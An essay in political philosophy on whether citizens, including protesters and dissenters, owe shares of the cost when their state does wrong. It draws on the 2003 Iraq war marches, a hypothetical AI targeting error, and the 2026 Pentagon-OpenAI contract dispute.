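Collins would amend the list. She doesn't see why rich residents should pay equal amounts when some are much richer than others, and thinks progressive taxes would often be a fair way to collect from people who benefited. She also thinks association can cross borders. If my state wronged you, perhaps only its residents can pay in a way that repairs relations between you and it. This last point would put Iraqis back among those who should pay, because Norway could pay to rebuild a Kuwaiti hospital without improving Kuwait's relations with Iraq.

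### Intentional citizenship and its two conditions

When the five grounds don't account for the full cost, Pasternak turns to intentional citizenship. An intentional citizen meets two conditions, and a state may divide the remaining cost equally among all who meet them.

The first condition is that she knowingly takes part in her state, for instance by obeying the law, paying taxes and voting. She doesn't have to like what the state does. Pasternak takes this idea from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, who holds that people act together when each intends to do their part toward a common result. In this sense, a pacifist scientist whose laboratory is funded by the defense ministry shares authorship of her country's military policy. An ordinary citizen only helps keep the state running, but she knows it will make some decisions she dislikes.

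More than 90 percent of Spaniards rejected their government's decision to join the 2003 war against Iraq. Anne Schwenkenbecher points out in *Comments on Responsible Citizens, Irresponsible States* that, on Pasternak's theory, Spain could still have charged them for compensation. Under that theory, voting for the other party, marching and even civil disobedience do not exempt a citizen from owing a share.

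The second condition is that her participation is genuine. It is genuine if she carries on when she could stop without unreasonable hardship. If stopping would bring unreasonable hardship, her participation is genuine only if she would carry on even without that hardship. Most people can't easily leave their country, so whether they meet this condition usually depends on what they would do in a situation they have never faced.

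Pasternak justifies holding participants liable by comparison with strict liability, the legal rule that makes some people pay for damage even when they were careful. A demolition firm that uses explosives has to pay for the neighbors' broken windows because it chose a risky business and keeps the profits. Pasternak thinks that people who act together take a similar gamble, since "we consciously give up full control over what these others will do". They share the credit if it goes well and the costs if it doesn't. But strict liability has to begin with a choice to accept the risk, and hardly anyone chose their state. Pasternak therefore needs the second condition, being willing to stay, which is the closest that most citizens come to having chosen.

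It also explains her exception for deception, since nobody can accept a gamble if someone is lying to them about what they are betting on. Pasternak distinguishes shallow secrets, which citizens know that any state keeps, from deep secrets, which hide things citizens would never have regarded as part of the common project. The redactions in the Pentagon's AI contracts look shallow, because Americans know that the contracts exist and that the military hides the details of such work. The redactions would be deep only if they covered something that few Americans could have accepted even in outline.

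Pasternak also exempts citizens when an official acts outside her legal authority. *Citizenship as strict liability* questions whether this exemption fits the rest of the theory, with the example of a corrupt official who licenses oil drilling that she knows to be dangerous. If citizens are liable because they took a risk, the risk surely included ending up with an official like her. This seems right, since someone who hires an investment manager also runs some risk that the manager will turn out to be a crook. It is also a good reply to Huseby, who thought citizens should not have to pay for an agent who exceeds her mandate.

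### Why Iraqis fall outside and most citizens of democracies inside

Pasternak (2021), in *Who should pay for a state's wrongdoings?*, grants that most Iraqis took part in Saddam's state by serving in its army, going to its rallies and informing on its critics. But she argues that they fail the second condition, because a government that tortured and indoctrinated them gave them no real chance to consider whether they wanted to be its citizens. As far as anyone can tell, they had every reason to think it had forced citizenship on them. She wants international bodies to pursue the people who were to blame.

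That covers Iraqis who were adults in 1990, but by 2022 many of the people paying had grown up under elected governments. Pasternak exempts them too because, according to Collins, she thinks intentional citizenship can justify charging people only if their state was democratic both when it did the wrong and when it paid. An Iraqi who voted in 2018 may have been a willing citizen of the new state, but she had no part in what the old state did.

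The same rule would exempt West German taxpayers in the 1950s, whom Stilz's argument includes. Pasternak would have to justify their taxes on another ground, such as blame, which would have applied to many of them.

The rule is less convincing for dictatorships that people believe in. *Citizenship as strict liability* points to states with a controlled press whose citizens are nonetheless politically active and say they are proud of their country. It suggests that making these citizens pay may be fitting if their beliefs are so much a part of them that they could not change their minds without becoming different people. The state's victims tend to resent its citizens along with its leaders, but that resentment is poor evidence of what the citizens owe. A person who has heard only one side all her life has had less chance to refuse the gamble, however sincerely she believes.

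Most citizens of democracies do count as intentional citizens. They pay their taxes and obey the law, and surveys suggest that they are willing to belong. In every country covered by Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, at least 80 percent of respondents said they felt attached to their country, and in most it was above 90 percent. Pasternak concludes that a democracy can usually assume its citizens are intentional and divide the costs equally among them.

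### Three dissenters

In the case from 2029, a Pentagon-funded AI model recommends the wrong target and Congress votes to compensate the families. If none of Pasternak's first five grounds covers the compensation, we have to ask which dissenters are intentional citizens.

The protester loves her country, knowingly takes part in the state, and would stay and take part even if moving were free, so she meets both conditions and owes an equal share. In Pasternak's view, her marches confirm this, because someone who petitions a government accepts that the decision is the government's to make. The protester could answer that she supports the state only if it doesn't gamble with everyone's lives. That condition is reasonable, but by her own account the state has now broken it, and she still doesn't want to leave.

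A second dissenter says that he would move to Canada if he could. He also knowingly takes part, so whether he is exempt depends on how great a burden leaving would be. If he is a software engineer with a job offer in Toronto and stays because he likes his house, the burden is not unreasonable, and he is an intentional citizen whatever he says. If he looks after a sick mother who could not come with him, the burden is unreasonable, and he is exempt because he would otherwise go.

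The test doesn't depend on why a citizen wants to leave, though. Read literally, it exempts a man who is content with his government but wants to live somewhere sunnier. Pasternak elsewhere describes the exempt as people who see the state as "an alien force in their lives". That description wouldn't cover him, and it is probably the better version of the condition.

The third dissenter is a Black American whose grandparents the state kept from voting. Pasternak thinks that many African Americans, like many members of national minorities such as Catalans and Scots, are not intentional citizens. If he takes part only because he has to, he owes nothing on this ground. But if he served in the army and is proud of it, he meets both conditions despite what the state did to his family, and he owes as much as anyone else.

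In practice the Treasury can't tell the two men apart, so it would charge both. Pasternak accepts that this infringes the rights of the man who is not an intentional citizen, but thinks the infringement can be justified. Collins is less sure that anyone could justify it to people whom the state has alienated, sometimes by force. It seems a lot to ask a man whom the government wronged, and never fully compensated, to help pay for its wrong to strangers.

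### Does taking part mean giving up control?

Collins disputes the comparison with gambling. She says people usually act together to gain control over something none of them could manage alone, and they don't give up control over one another because they never had it. If officials then escape our control and do something terrible, it isn't obvious that we accepted this in advance.

The best reply is that joining a group can be both a gamble and a way to gain influence. Someone who joins a crew to sail a ship she couldn't sail alone gains some influence over where it goes, but she also takes on the risk of a drunken helmsman. Collins's description fits small groups, where each member can affect what the group does. It fits a country of 340 million less well, because each citizen has very little influence and is heavily exposed to other people's decisions. Citizenship can therefore fairly be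 called a gamble, but that doesn't settle how to divide the losses, and Collins is right that Pasternak needs a further argument for equal shares.

### What do surveys of attachment measure?

Collins also doubts Pasternak's use of the surveys. A person can feel strongly attached to her country, accept it as her fate, and still leave tomorrow if she could. *Citizenship as strict liability* adds that respondents may have been thinking of their nation, or of a place they love, rather than of the institutions that tax them.

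Pasternak answers that most people don't separate country, nation and state. The essay offers her a stronger answer, which is to combine the surveys with how people behave. People vote, serve on juries and say they are attached, and few of them actively oppose the state. This is decent evidence that most would carry on without being forced to.

This evidence is weaker for dissenters. If a lack of protest is a sign that people accept their state, then protest should be some evidence that they don't, yet Pasternak treats protesters as willing participants. She can say that the surveys describe only whole populations, but then they provide little evidence about the people most likely to object to the bill. Collins wants a survey that tests for intentional citizenship directly, which seems a better way to settle this than more argument about the word "attached".

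### Should liability depend on what someone thinks?

Schwenkenbecher worries about basing liability on attitudes at all, and raises several difficult cases. If someone obeys the law out of habit and fear of embarrassment and has never thought about the state, it is unclear whether he knowingly takes part. A career criminal exploits the peace that other people's obedience makes possible but doesn't intend to support the state, so he apparently owes nothing. Others feel alienated because they believe absurd things, such as that their government invented a pandemic. The middle-class Germans who joined the Red Army Faction, a terrorist group, were deeply alienated from a state that had hardly mistreated them.

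Pasternak has an answer for the man of habit because she doesn't require citizens to keep their role in mind all the time. If asked, he would presumably agree that his taxes keep the government going. The criminal may still have to pay on one of the earlier grounds, such as having profited from the wrong.

The real problem is alienation that rests on false beliefs, so Schwenkenbecher suggests requiring people who claim to be alienated to take adequate care in forming their view of the state. This would deny the exemption to conspiracy theorists but keep it for people the state has really mistreated. It would also make the theory less subjective, because someone would have to judge whether a citizen's reasons are good enough. An opponent of frontier AI spending would qualify if she feels alienated because she has read the contracts, but not if her alienation rests on the belief that an AI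 already runs the White House.

### Fair play as an alternative

Another way around the problem is to base liability on fair play, the principle that people who accept the benefits of a common scheme owe a share of its costs, whatever they think of it. A state that dropped its debts with every change of government could hardly borrow money or sign treaties. Citizens benefit when their state can do both, so they should help pay its existing debts. This argument makes the career criminal liable. It may also make Iraqis after 2003 liable, because their new government inherited the old one's oil wells as well as its debts.

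Collins had already criticized an argument of this kind in *Distributing States' Duties* (2016), which describes five teenagers who do odd jobs together and share the pay. One of them, Tim, is chatting instead of watching his step on a staircase. He drops his end of a bookcase, which slides down and breaks a child's foot. Another, Dawn, had put on heavy shoes and taken great care. Under the fair-play argument, she seems to owe part of the medical bill because she shares the pay. But the group could send the bill to Tim and keep sharing the pay without the arrangement collapsing. If benefits and costs can be separated so easily, accepting the benefits doesn't commit Dawn to sharing the costs.

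Someone who favors fair play can say that states are different, because foreigners deal with a state as a whole and need to know that it will pay. That is true, and it explains well why Iraq had to pay Kuwait, but not why a schoolteacher in Baghdad should pay as much as one of Saddam's generals. How a state divides the bill among its citizens is a separate question, and answering it takes a more exact standard than "a fair share of the costs".

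### Collins's method of tracing costs to their source

Collins starts from most of the links on Miller's list, such as wrongdoing, benefit, capacity and association, and calls them sources of duty. Unlike Miller, she offers a two-step formula for combining them. She first divides the cost among the sources in proportion to how much each contributes to the state's duty. She then divides each source's share among citizens according to how far that source applies to each of them.

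Suppose the teenagers owe the child help partly because Tim was careless and partly because they are able to help, and the carelessness counts twice as much. Then Tim alone pays two thirds of the bill, and everyone, including Dawn, shares the remaining third according to their means. A state could roughly imitate this split with targeted taxes.

Collins applies the same reasoning to Americans who protested against the invasion of Iraq. They could rightly refuse to contribute if their state owed Iraqis help only because it had done wrong, but they should contribute if it owed help because it was able to give it, since they are able to as well. In both cases, what they owe depends on facts about them rather than on a theory of what membership involves.

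Collins calls it a shortfall when wrongdoers are dead or too poor to cover their part. Other citizens may have to make it up, but only if the remaining sources of the duty are strong enough to require the payment by themselves. Her example is a billion dollars that Australia owes to Aboriginal people, with half the duty based on wrongdoing, 30 percent on capacity and 20 percent on benefit. If no living Australian did wrong, capacity accounts for 60 percent of the bill and benefit for 40 percent. If a few living wrongdoers can pay 100 million, the other 900 million is divided according to capacity and benefit. (Collins divides that sum 67 to 33, but her weights give 60 to 40.) If capacity and benefit together could justify only half a billion, Australia should pay only that much.

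Collins mentions Iraq and Kuwait as an example of a damaged relationship between states, which can give a state reasons to pay that have nothing to do with guilt. But ordinary Iraqis had gained little and could afford little, so the most her method could demand of them was surely well below 2,000 dollars each. She suggests that several states might share a cost when one state's citizens can't fairly bear it. The Security Council reduced the rate but never asked anyone else to pay the difference.

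### Dividing a bill of 100 units

An example with invented figures shows how much the methods differ. A country of five people owes 100 units for a wrong that its AI spending caused. An official signed the contracts despite knowing the danger, and has only 20 units in savings. An investor lobbied for the contracts and made a fortune from them. The other three are the protester, the opposition voter, and someone who couldn't be bothered to vote.

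The official bears 80 percent of the blame, the investor 16 percent and the non-voter 4 percent. Suppose Collins's method gives wrongdoing a weight of 50, capacity to pay 30 and benefit 20. Excluding the official's savings, the investor has half of the country's capacity to pay, and the last three people have a sixth each. Only the investor benefited.

| | Equal shares | By blame: owed | By blame: collected | Collins, if the official could pay | Collins, with the shortfall covered |
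|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 20 | 80 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Investor | 20 | 16 | 16 | 43 | 57 |
| Protester | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Opposition voter | 20 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 7 |
| Non-voter | 20 | 4 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 40 | 100 | 100 |

Equal shares raise the full sum but charge the protester as much as the official who signed the contracts. Dividing the bill by blame spares her, but the victims get only 40 units because the official can't pay what he owes. Under Collins's method, he owes 40 units for his wrongdoing and pays 20. The method divides the missing 20 units in a 60 to 40 ratio, assigning another 12 by capacity and another 8 by benefit. The investor pays 14 of those 20 units, and the other three pay 2 each.

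Under her fourth ground, Pasternak too would charge the investor much of the bill before turning to equal shares, because his gains are easy to identify. She and Collins differ most when a state can't work out who was to blame or who gained. In those cases Pasternak lets the state charge all intentional citizens the same amount, while Collins would have it approximate each person's share through taxes on wealth and on the activity that did the damage.

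An obvious objection to Collins's method is that someone has to invent the weights. If wrongdoing were weighted at 80 and capacity at 20, the protester would owe about 3 units before the shortfall instead of 5. Collins admits that precise numbers will rarely be plausible and that people with different views will have to compromise, but they would do so through politics, where the investor can lobby more effectively than the protester.

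Pasternak hopes that international bodies can learn to confiscate money from the people who run repressive states. Collins also asks why, if they can, nobody should do the same to guilty officials in democracies. This matters to the dissenter because, in the example, the protester's share rises from 5 units to 7 when the official can't pay, and it would rise again if the investor moved his money abroad.

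## The 2003 protests against the Iraq war: is having objected enough?

On Pasternak's theory, marching against a policy doesn't exempt a citizen from helping to pay for the damage it does, though she usually pays afterwards. The people who marched against the invasion of Iraq on 15 February 2003 objected before it started, and when it started anyway, each of them had to decide whether she had done her part. Philosophers would give her very different answers, because they disagree about when a citizen is to blame for a war and whether she belongs to the state that wages it.

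### The marches and the invasion

The Stop the War Coalition, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Muslim Association of Britain organized the London march. London Museum's *Stop the War 2003* puts the crowd at between one and two million, and says that even the lowest estimate makes it the city's largest political demonstration. AP's *Millions take to streets worldwide to protest U.S. attack plans* reported at least 750,000. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The legacy of London's Iraq War march of 2003*, the organizers claimed two million and the police counted fewer than one million. Britain had about 60 million people, so the crowd equaled between one in eighty and one in thirty of the population.

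Counts for other cities vary just as much. AP reported that police in Rome estimated one million protesters, while organizers claimed three million. DW's *Global Protests Largest in Decades* (2003) treated three million as a conservative estimate for Rome and put the worldwide total at six to eleven million in 600 cities. Guinness World Records' *Largest anti-war rally* mentions estimates as high as 10 to 15 million.

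In Berlin, several cabinet ministers joined the march even though Chancellor Schröder had asked them not to. Germany already wanted to give the weapons inspectors in Iraq more time, so the Berlin marchers were mostly objecting to other governments' plans, while the London marchers were objecting to their own government's. American and British forces invaded on 20 March, not quite five weeks after the marches.

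The slogan people remember is "Not in our name", or "Not in my name". Taken literally, it means that the war was not the marchers' war. A marcher might also have meant that nobody should blame her for it, or that she intended to stop it. Once the invasion had begun, some of these claims could be true while others were false.

### Blame depends on what a citizen could have done

The American political philosopher Michael Walzer published *Just and Unjust Wars* in 1977, soon after the Vietnam War, which he had opposed. Like Jaspers and Arendt, he separates the costs of an unjust war from the blame for it.

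Walzer borrows a principle about blame from J. Glenn Gray, a philosopher who wrote a memoir of his service in the Second World War. Gray held that the more freely people can act in public affairs, the more guilt they bear for evil done in everyone's name. A Londoner in 2003 could march, vote and complain to the newspapers, so she was more to blame for the Iraq war than a shopkeeper in Baghdad was for Saddam's invasion of Kuwait.

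Gray added that a conscientious person can nearly always remember an occasion when he should have spoken up and didn't. Walzer agrees that conscientious people feel this way, but he thinks we still need a standard for distinguishing them, because some people plainly fail worse than others. A decent German in 1945 was right to feel ashamed of what Germany had done, but Walzer would not blame him for it unless there was something he could and should have done at the time.

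Walzer's example of someone with a greater chance to act is Ernst von Weizsäcker, the second most senior official in the German foreign ministry from 1938 to 1943. The Nuremberg judges first convicted him of helping to prepare aggressive war, then reversed the conviction because he had opposed the war inside the ministry and passed information to Hitler's enemies. But when the SS asked the ministry for its opinion on the deportation and murder of the Jews, he raised no objection, hoping to keep his post and work for peace later. His opposition to the war did not excuse this silence, for which he got seven years in prison. Walzer thinks he should also have resigned, even though failing to resign was not a crime.

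Most marchers had no office to resign from. In *Just War, Citizens' Responsibility, and Public Intellectuals*, Nadeau reads Walzer as giving ordinary citizens only a weak responsibility for their country's wars, since governments decide on wars largely without consulting them. Nadeau argues that public intellectuals have a much stronger responsibility because of their role in public debate. On this view, a nurse with two small children and one free Saturday may have done all anyone could ask of her by marching. A well-known columnist who also marched, but then wrote nothing about the war before the invasion, did much less than he could have.

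So Walzer excuses only the citizen who has done what she could, and having marched may not be enough. She also has to keep meeting his standard. In April 2003 the nurse could still write to her member of Parliament, and two years later she could vote. Her actions up to February determine only whether she was to blame for what had happened by then. Walzer's standard also needs a separate account of how much a citizen *should* do, because almost everyone *could* do more.

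### Were the marchers part of the state at all?

Holly Lawford-Smith, in *Not in Their Name* (2019), thinks that ordinary citizens are almost never to blame for what a democratic state does, whether they march or not, because they aren't part of the state. On her view, a state consists of the government, the legislature, the courts and the people they employ. In Australia that comes to about 300,000 people, which leaves out the other twenty-odd million.

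To support this, she argues that a state can do wrong only if it can form beliefs, understand moral reasons and choose between options. She considers several ways a whole population might meet these conditions and rejects each of them.

The most demanding theories of group agency require a group to keep its decisions consistent, even when that means departing from what most of its members want. Suppose citizens decided everything by referendum. One majority might vote to cut taxes, another to spend more on hospitals, and a third to balance the budget. Each vote makes sense alone, but nobody could carry out all three, and a public that always follows its majorities has no way to resolve the conflict.

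Less demanding theories require only that the members share an intention or a commitment. Many citizens share a commitment to something vague, such as the rule of law, but Britons in 2003 had no shared commitment to invading Iraq. The weakest theories, such as Kutz's, require only that people mean to play some part in a common enterprise. Lawford-Smith accepts that many citizens mean to do this, but she doesn't think millions of loosely coordinated people can weigh a moral choice together and act on the result. In her view, then, there is no group to blame.

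If she is right, "Not in our name" was literally true of the London marchers, and just as true of neighbors who had supported the war. State employees, however, all share culpability for what the state does, in proportion to their role and influence, even if they privately disagree. A clerk in a London tax office who marched in February would therefore bear a little of the blame for the war, while a plumber who cheered it on would bear none, though one could presumably still criticize him for cheering.

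Critics think this test of membership is too strict. Pasternak points out that the clerk has no more say over a war than the plumber. Lawford-Smith counts the clerk as a member because clerks carry out the state's decisions, but citizens who pay taxes and obey the law also help to carry them out. Lawford-Smith answers that the clerk chose her job, whereas most people never chose their state. Pasternak doubts that choice determines membership, since many people identify with a state they can't leave and feel shame at what it does. She suggests that a state's members include both a core of people who make decisions and a periphery of citizens who keep it going.

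Pasternak seems to be right about membership. People who pay a football club's annual fee are members of the club, though none of them picks the team. But being members doesn't put them at fault when the manager picks it badly. Lawford-Smith could give up her view of who belongs to the state and still hold that people on the periphery are not to blame for the core's decisions. The shame many citizens feel doesn't refute this because, as Walzer noticed, people can rightly be ashamed of things they are not to blame for.

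Even if she is right about blame, the marchers may still have had something to do, like the woman walking past the road accident.

### Taking part without agreeing

Jubb sets two conditions for a citizen to count as participating in what the state does. The first, breadth, is that some shared project must be wide enough to include both the citizen's actions and the state's. The second, joint authorship, is that the citizen must act to further that project and not merely serve as its tool.

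Jubb explains these with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams. George, an unemployed chemist, takes a job in a laboratory that makes chemical and biological weapons. If he had refused, a keener scientist would have taken the post, so George makes the laboratory less dangerous. Most people still feel that he is implicated in its work. Jubb adds Georgina, who studies how diseases spread and whose results happen to help the weapons makers. She is not a participant, because she doesn't organize her work around their aims. Neither is Geoff, a convict whom the laboratory uses as a test subject against his will.

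The London marcher looks more like George than like the other two. George could tell his superiors every morning that he refused them permission to use his work, and he would still be a participant as long as he kept doing it. Similarly, the marcher kept paying her taxes and obeying the law after the march. But George's job is to make weapons, while she is only helping to keep Britain going, and it isn't obvious that invading Iraq is part of that project. Jubb thinks the state's project is to provide an order in which people with different aims can live together, but he doesn't settle its limits. The British government claimed that the invasion would protect Britain from attack. If that claim was honest, the war falls within the project more easily than if it was a pretext.

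Jubb tests his conditions on historical cases. He thinks North Koreans are not joint authors of what their state does, because it leaves them almost no room to form purposes of their own. Germans under the Nazis mostly were, and so were white Americans under the segregation laws, because both systems relied on people accepting the state's right to rule. Secrecy can also keep citizens from being joint authors. In the 1980s Shirley Porter, who ran Westminster City Council in London, sold off council homes in marginal districts to replace poorer tenants with likely Conservative voters. She hid the scheme from the public, so Jubb doesn't think British citizens in general had to answer for it. The invasion of Iraq was public, so this exception doesn't apply to it.

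These judgments are about whole populations, but a dissenter wants to know whether they apply to her. If she accepts Parliament's right to decide but hates the decision, she apparently accepts the state's right to rule and so counts as a participant. That seems fair for London in 2003, but judging the whole population together would be much harsher on a German who rejected Hitler's right to rule while his neighbors accepted it. Jubb says he still needs an account of what acceptance involves, short of consent. A participant in his sense may still be free of blame.

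Stilz reached a similar conclusion about Iraq by arguing that the state acts with its citizens' authority. Begby (2012), in *Collective Responsibility for Unjust Wars*, replies that her argument could cover only acts that were unjustified but excusable. He doesn't think the invasion was excusable, and he doubts that any historical case fits. Jubb's account avoids this problem because it doesn't require a wrong to be excusable before citizens have to help repair it.

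### Beerbohm and the dissenter's further duties

Eric Beerbohm demands more of the marchers. *In Our Name* treats citizens as sharing, to different degrees, in the authorship of injustice. Those who deliberately act together to bring an injustice about are "coprincipals", like partners in a crime. More often, people only help put unjust representatives in power, and so are accessories. One vote almost never decides an election, but it changes the total, and a wide margin can let a leader claim a mandate.

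Voting against an unjust candidate doesn't free a citizen from responsibility, because she still supports and benefits from the institutions he works in. Withdrawing from politics doesn't free her either. She can become an accessory by failing to help reform unjust institutions, or by not bothering to find out that they are unjust.

Beerbohm therefore tells citizens to reduce their "complicity footprint". Much of this work is mental. A citizen has to form rough principles of justice and test them against arguments she dislikes, but she can do this by reading or talking with friends, and nobody can require her to join public debates. When she sees her state committing an injustice, however, she has a duty to protest and to offset it by doing something that cancels out her own contribution.

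On this view, a marcher could not consider herself finished in March 2003. She still supported a state that was now at war, so she had more and more to offset. It is hard to say how much, because Beerbohm has to measure her support and her protest in the same way, and neither of two possible measures gives a clear amount. If he measures the difference each makes, both are close to zero. If he measures the part she plays, then marching counts as playing a part in opposing the war, and one Saturday might offset a year of taxes.

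Schwartzberg, who reviewed the book, asks how its theory would compare three people. The first voted for an apparently just candidate who later backed an unjust war that nobody could have foreseen. The second voted for an opponent with no chance of winning. The third didn't vote because she thought all the candidates were prone to injustice. Beerbohm ties liability to causal contribution, which should help rank them. But he also holds opposition voters responsible, even though he grants that their votes didn't cause the wrong. Their responsibility must then rest on the support they give the state or the benefits they get from it. If it rests on benefits, Jubb's doubts about benefit as a source of duty apply too.

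Schwartzberg also worries that so much attention to one's own contribution to injustice encourages a narcissistic concern with staying innocent. That is a fair complaint about someone who withdraws from politics for that reason, but less so about Beerbohm, who rules out withdrawal and wants citizens to act against the injustice itself.

### Can a whole citizenry be to blame?

In *Citizenship in a Globalised World* (2021), Christine Hobden argues that the citizens of a democracy can be collectively morally responsible for what their state does at home and abroad. She told STIAS, a South African research institute, that citizens as a collective have duties to hold their state accountable for acting justly in the world. On this view, the marchers belonged to a citizenry that was responsible for the war, however hard they had tried to prevent it. Their individual duties could still differ, because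 Hobden adjusts each person's burden of putting things right to their capacity, their influence and how much they benefit.

A 2023 exchange over the book concerned who is to blame. Stilz (2023), in *Are citizens responsible for global wrongs?*, finds it hard to make sense of collective culpability and would rather look at what each individual did to contribute to a wrong. This is consistent with her earlier work on the Iraq war, in which she held the war's opponents liable but not culpable.

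On Hobden's account, citizens may carry unequal burdens, but they all belong equally to the group that is morally responsible, and membership exposes each of them to blame, demands for an apology and, where justified, even collective punishment. Shuk Ying Chan objects that a theory which takes unequal positions seriously can't say this about people whom the same state oppresses. She suggests that marginalized citizens may instead have a responsibility to one another, as subjects of a common oppression, to correct what the state does. Hobden replies that her book is meant to change how we think about citizenship in a world of separate states, and concedes that the right action will not always be clear.

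Stilz and Chan are more convincing about blame. If the nurse did everything she could to stop the war, it is hard to see how the citizenry's culpability for it would change our judgment of her. Hobden's account is more useful about what remains to be done. If the citizens together have a duty to hold their state to account, one person's march can't fulfil it, and that duty remains even if she is not to blame for the war.

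### What an objection can do

On the twentieth anniversary of the marches, Parry (2023) asked in *What's the Point of Protest?* what value they could have had, given that they failed. One possibility is that protest expresses solidarity by affirming the worth of people whom others are mistreating. Parry thinks this can make it worth protesting China's oppression of the Uyghurs even if the protest is very unlikely to move China's leaders. He is less sure that solidarity explains the value of a march against one specific decision, and he offers another explanation for the 2003 marches.

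Parry imagines a city that plans to evict people from their homes to build a shopping center, which it justifies by saying the project will bring jobs to the young. Gina is young and unemployed. She pays no taxes and owns no shares, so she contributes nothing to the project, but the city is using her interests to justify the evictions. Parry thinks she has good reason to say publicly that it may not use them this way. Likewise, the British government said it was going to war partly to keep Britons safe, and the marchers refused to let it use their safety as a justification.

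The philosopher Tena Thau replied in LSE's *What's the Point of Protest? A Reply to Parry* (2023) that the slogan had a simpler meaning, which was that the war was in the marchers' name because their own government was waging it. This gave them a special responsibility to try to stop it. She accepts that a march can be worth joining because it might change a policy, contribute to a larger movement, or show support for a group of people. But she denies that it has value merely because it keeps the marcher free of complicity, and fears that people who feel free of complicity will stop working to end the harm. The protest movement faded after 2003, and Thau thinks the marchers should have tried harder. She cites an estimate by Brown University's Costs of War Project that the violence in Iraq directly killed between 275,000 and 306,000 people.

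Parry and Thau are partly discussing different effects of an objection. It may free the objector from blame, show solidarity with the victims, change the policy, or end her duty to act. The London march failed to change the policy, but it may still have shown Iraqis that many Britons cared what happened to them. If the nurse could have done no more, she was not to blame for the invasion. Parry's point also favors the marchers, since a government can hardly claim to be acting for people who have publicly told it not to.

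None of this ended her duty, if she had one. A duty to help stop a war ends when the war does, when nothing more she could reasonably do would help, or when she has done her fair share. Having marched once doesn't show that any of these conditions was met. If Blair had called off the invasion in early March because of a quarrel with Washington, her duty to oppose it would have ended even though her march had achieved nothing.

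An objection can succeed in changing a policy without clearing the objector of blame or showing solidarity with the people the policy would harm. A minister who turned against the invasion after spending a year planning it might have been the only person able to prevent it. If he had, his objection would have been the most useful one anyone made, but he would still have been to blame for the planning. And a voter who opposed the war only because it would cost too much might have helped to stop it without showing any solidarity with Iraqis.

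### When the government decides again

The marchers in February 2003 opposed a single decision, whether to invade. After the invasion in March, governments made many more decisions, about how long to stay, how many troops to send and how much to spend. By objecting to the invasion, a marcher had done nothing about those later decisions, although anyone who knew her could guess what she thought of them.

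Frontier AI spending has been a series of decisions from the start. The Pentagon makes a new choice each time it commits money under the awards, and Congress votes on a defense budget every year. When the protester marched against the contracts, she opposed the choices that officials had made or were about to make. If the spending is wrong and they commit another fifty million dollars next spring, that will be a new wrong, and she will have a new chance to oppose it. She may also know more by then. Citizens learned things from the contract papers released in September 2026 that they could not have objected to a year earlier, and by Walzer's standard, people who can do more have more to answer for.

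What she has done still counts in some ways. She doesn't need to restate her disagreement every January, and later events can't make her to blame for payments she did her best to prevent. The opposition voter has a weaker claim to have objected. He voted in November 2024, and the Pentagon didn't announce the first of the four awards until June 2025, so unless he has spoken up since, he has never objected to them.

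## The Pentagon's 2026 contract with OpenAI: protest and boycott aimed at the supplier

The London marchers of 2003 could pressure only governments. Opponents of the Pentagon's 2026 agreement with OpenAI could also pressure the company, which needs to keep its engineers and paying customers. OpenAI changed the agreement within three days of announcing it, but the changes dealt with surveillance, and the Pentagon kept buying AI.

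### From the break with Anthropic to the rally

According to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, the dispute began when the Pentagon demanded that AI companies permit "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a person deciding to. The talks collapsed on 27 February 2026, and President Trump ordered the government to phase out Anthropic's tools within six months. Hours later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks and said it protected against the same two uses. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called OpenAI's approach "safety theater".

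Some Google and OpenAI employees had objected before there was a deal. In an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", they urged their companies' leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The letter had just over 200 signatures when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on it on 27 February, while the Pentagon was still negotiating with both companies. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450 signatures, almost 400 of them from Google employees. By 3 March more than 900 people had signed, according to Farrell's *Pentagon deal sparks protest outside of OpenAI HQ in San Francisco* (2026).

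Customers reacted over the weekend. The Atlantic Council (2026), a think tank, reported that uninstalls of the ChatGPT app jumped 295 percent overnight. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's App Store. Users can delete an app without cancelling their subscription, and the uninstall figure doesn't show how many of them had been paying.

On Saturday Altman took questions on X and admitted that the deal had been "rushed". On Monday 2 March he announced additions to it and conceded that it had looked "sloppy and opportunistic". About fifty people rallied outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on Tuesday, according to the technology news site Futurism, but that was too late to have caused the changes. Altman's apologetic tone suggests that he was responding to pressure, but uninstalls, criticism from employees and complaints from lawyers all came in the same three days, so it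 is hard to tell which of them moved him.

QuitGPT, the group behind the rally, formed before the contract. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation*, drawing on MIT Technology Review, reported that dozens of left-leaning teenagers and twentysomethings had started it in late January. They objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to a pro-Trump fund, and that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened résumés with a tool built on ChatGPT. By mid-February the organizers said 17,000 people had signed up. They later claimed 700,000 pledges to cancel, but Dagens' *'GoodbyeGPT' campaign claims 700,000 users are abandoning ChatGPT* noted that nobody could independently verify the figure. Even 700,000 would be less than a tenth of one percent of ChatGPT's nearly 900 million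 weekly users.

### What the new wording covers

Press reports disagree about whether Altman's changes covered autonomous weapons. Farrell listed a ban on directing such weapons among Altman's promises, while Futurism said his statement about the changes never mentioned autonomous weapons. The passages published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) explain the difference. The text OpenAI released on 28 February already had a clause on autonomous weapons, and the language it added on 2 March concerns only surveillance.

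That weapons clause is narrower than the ban OpenAI describes. It forbids the Pentagon to let the system direct such weapons by itself, but only where the law or the Pentagon's own policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when it signed, even if they are later loosened. OpenAI relies more on its models running only in the cloud, since a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. That limit may well keep a model from flying a drone, but a model in a data center could still recommend a target to an officer who has thirty seconds to approve it.

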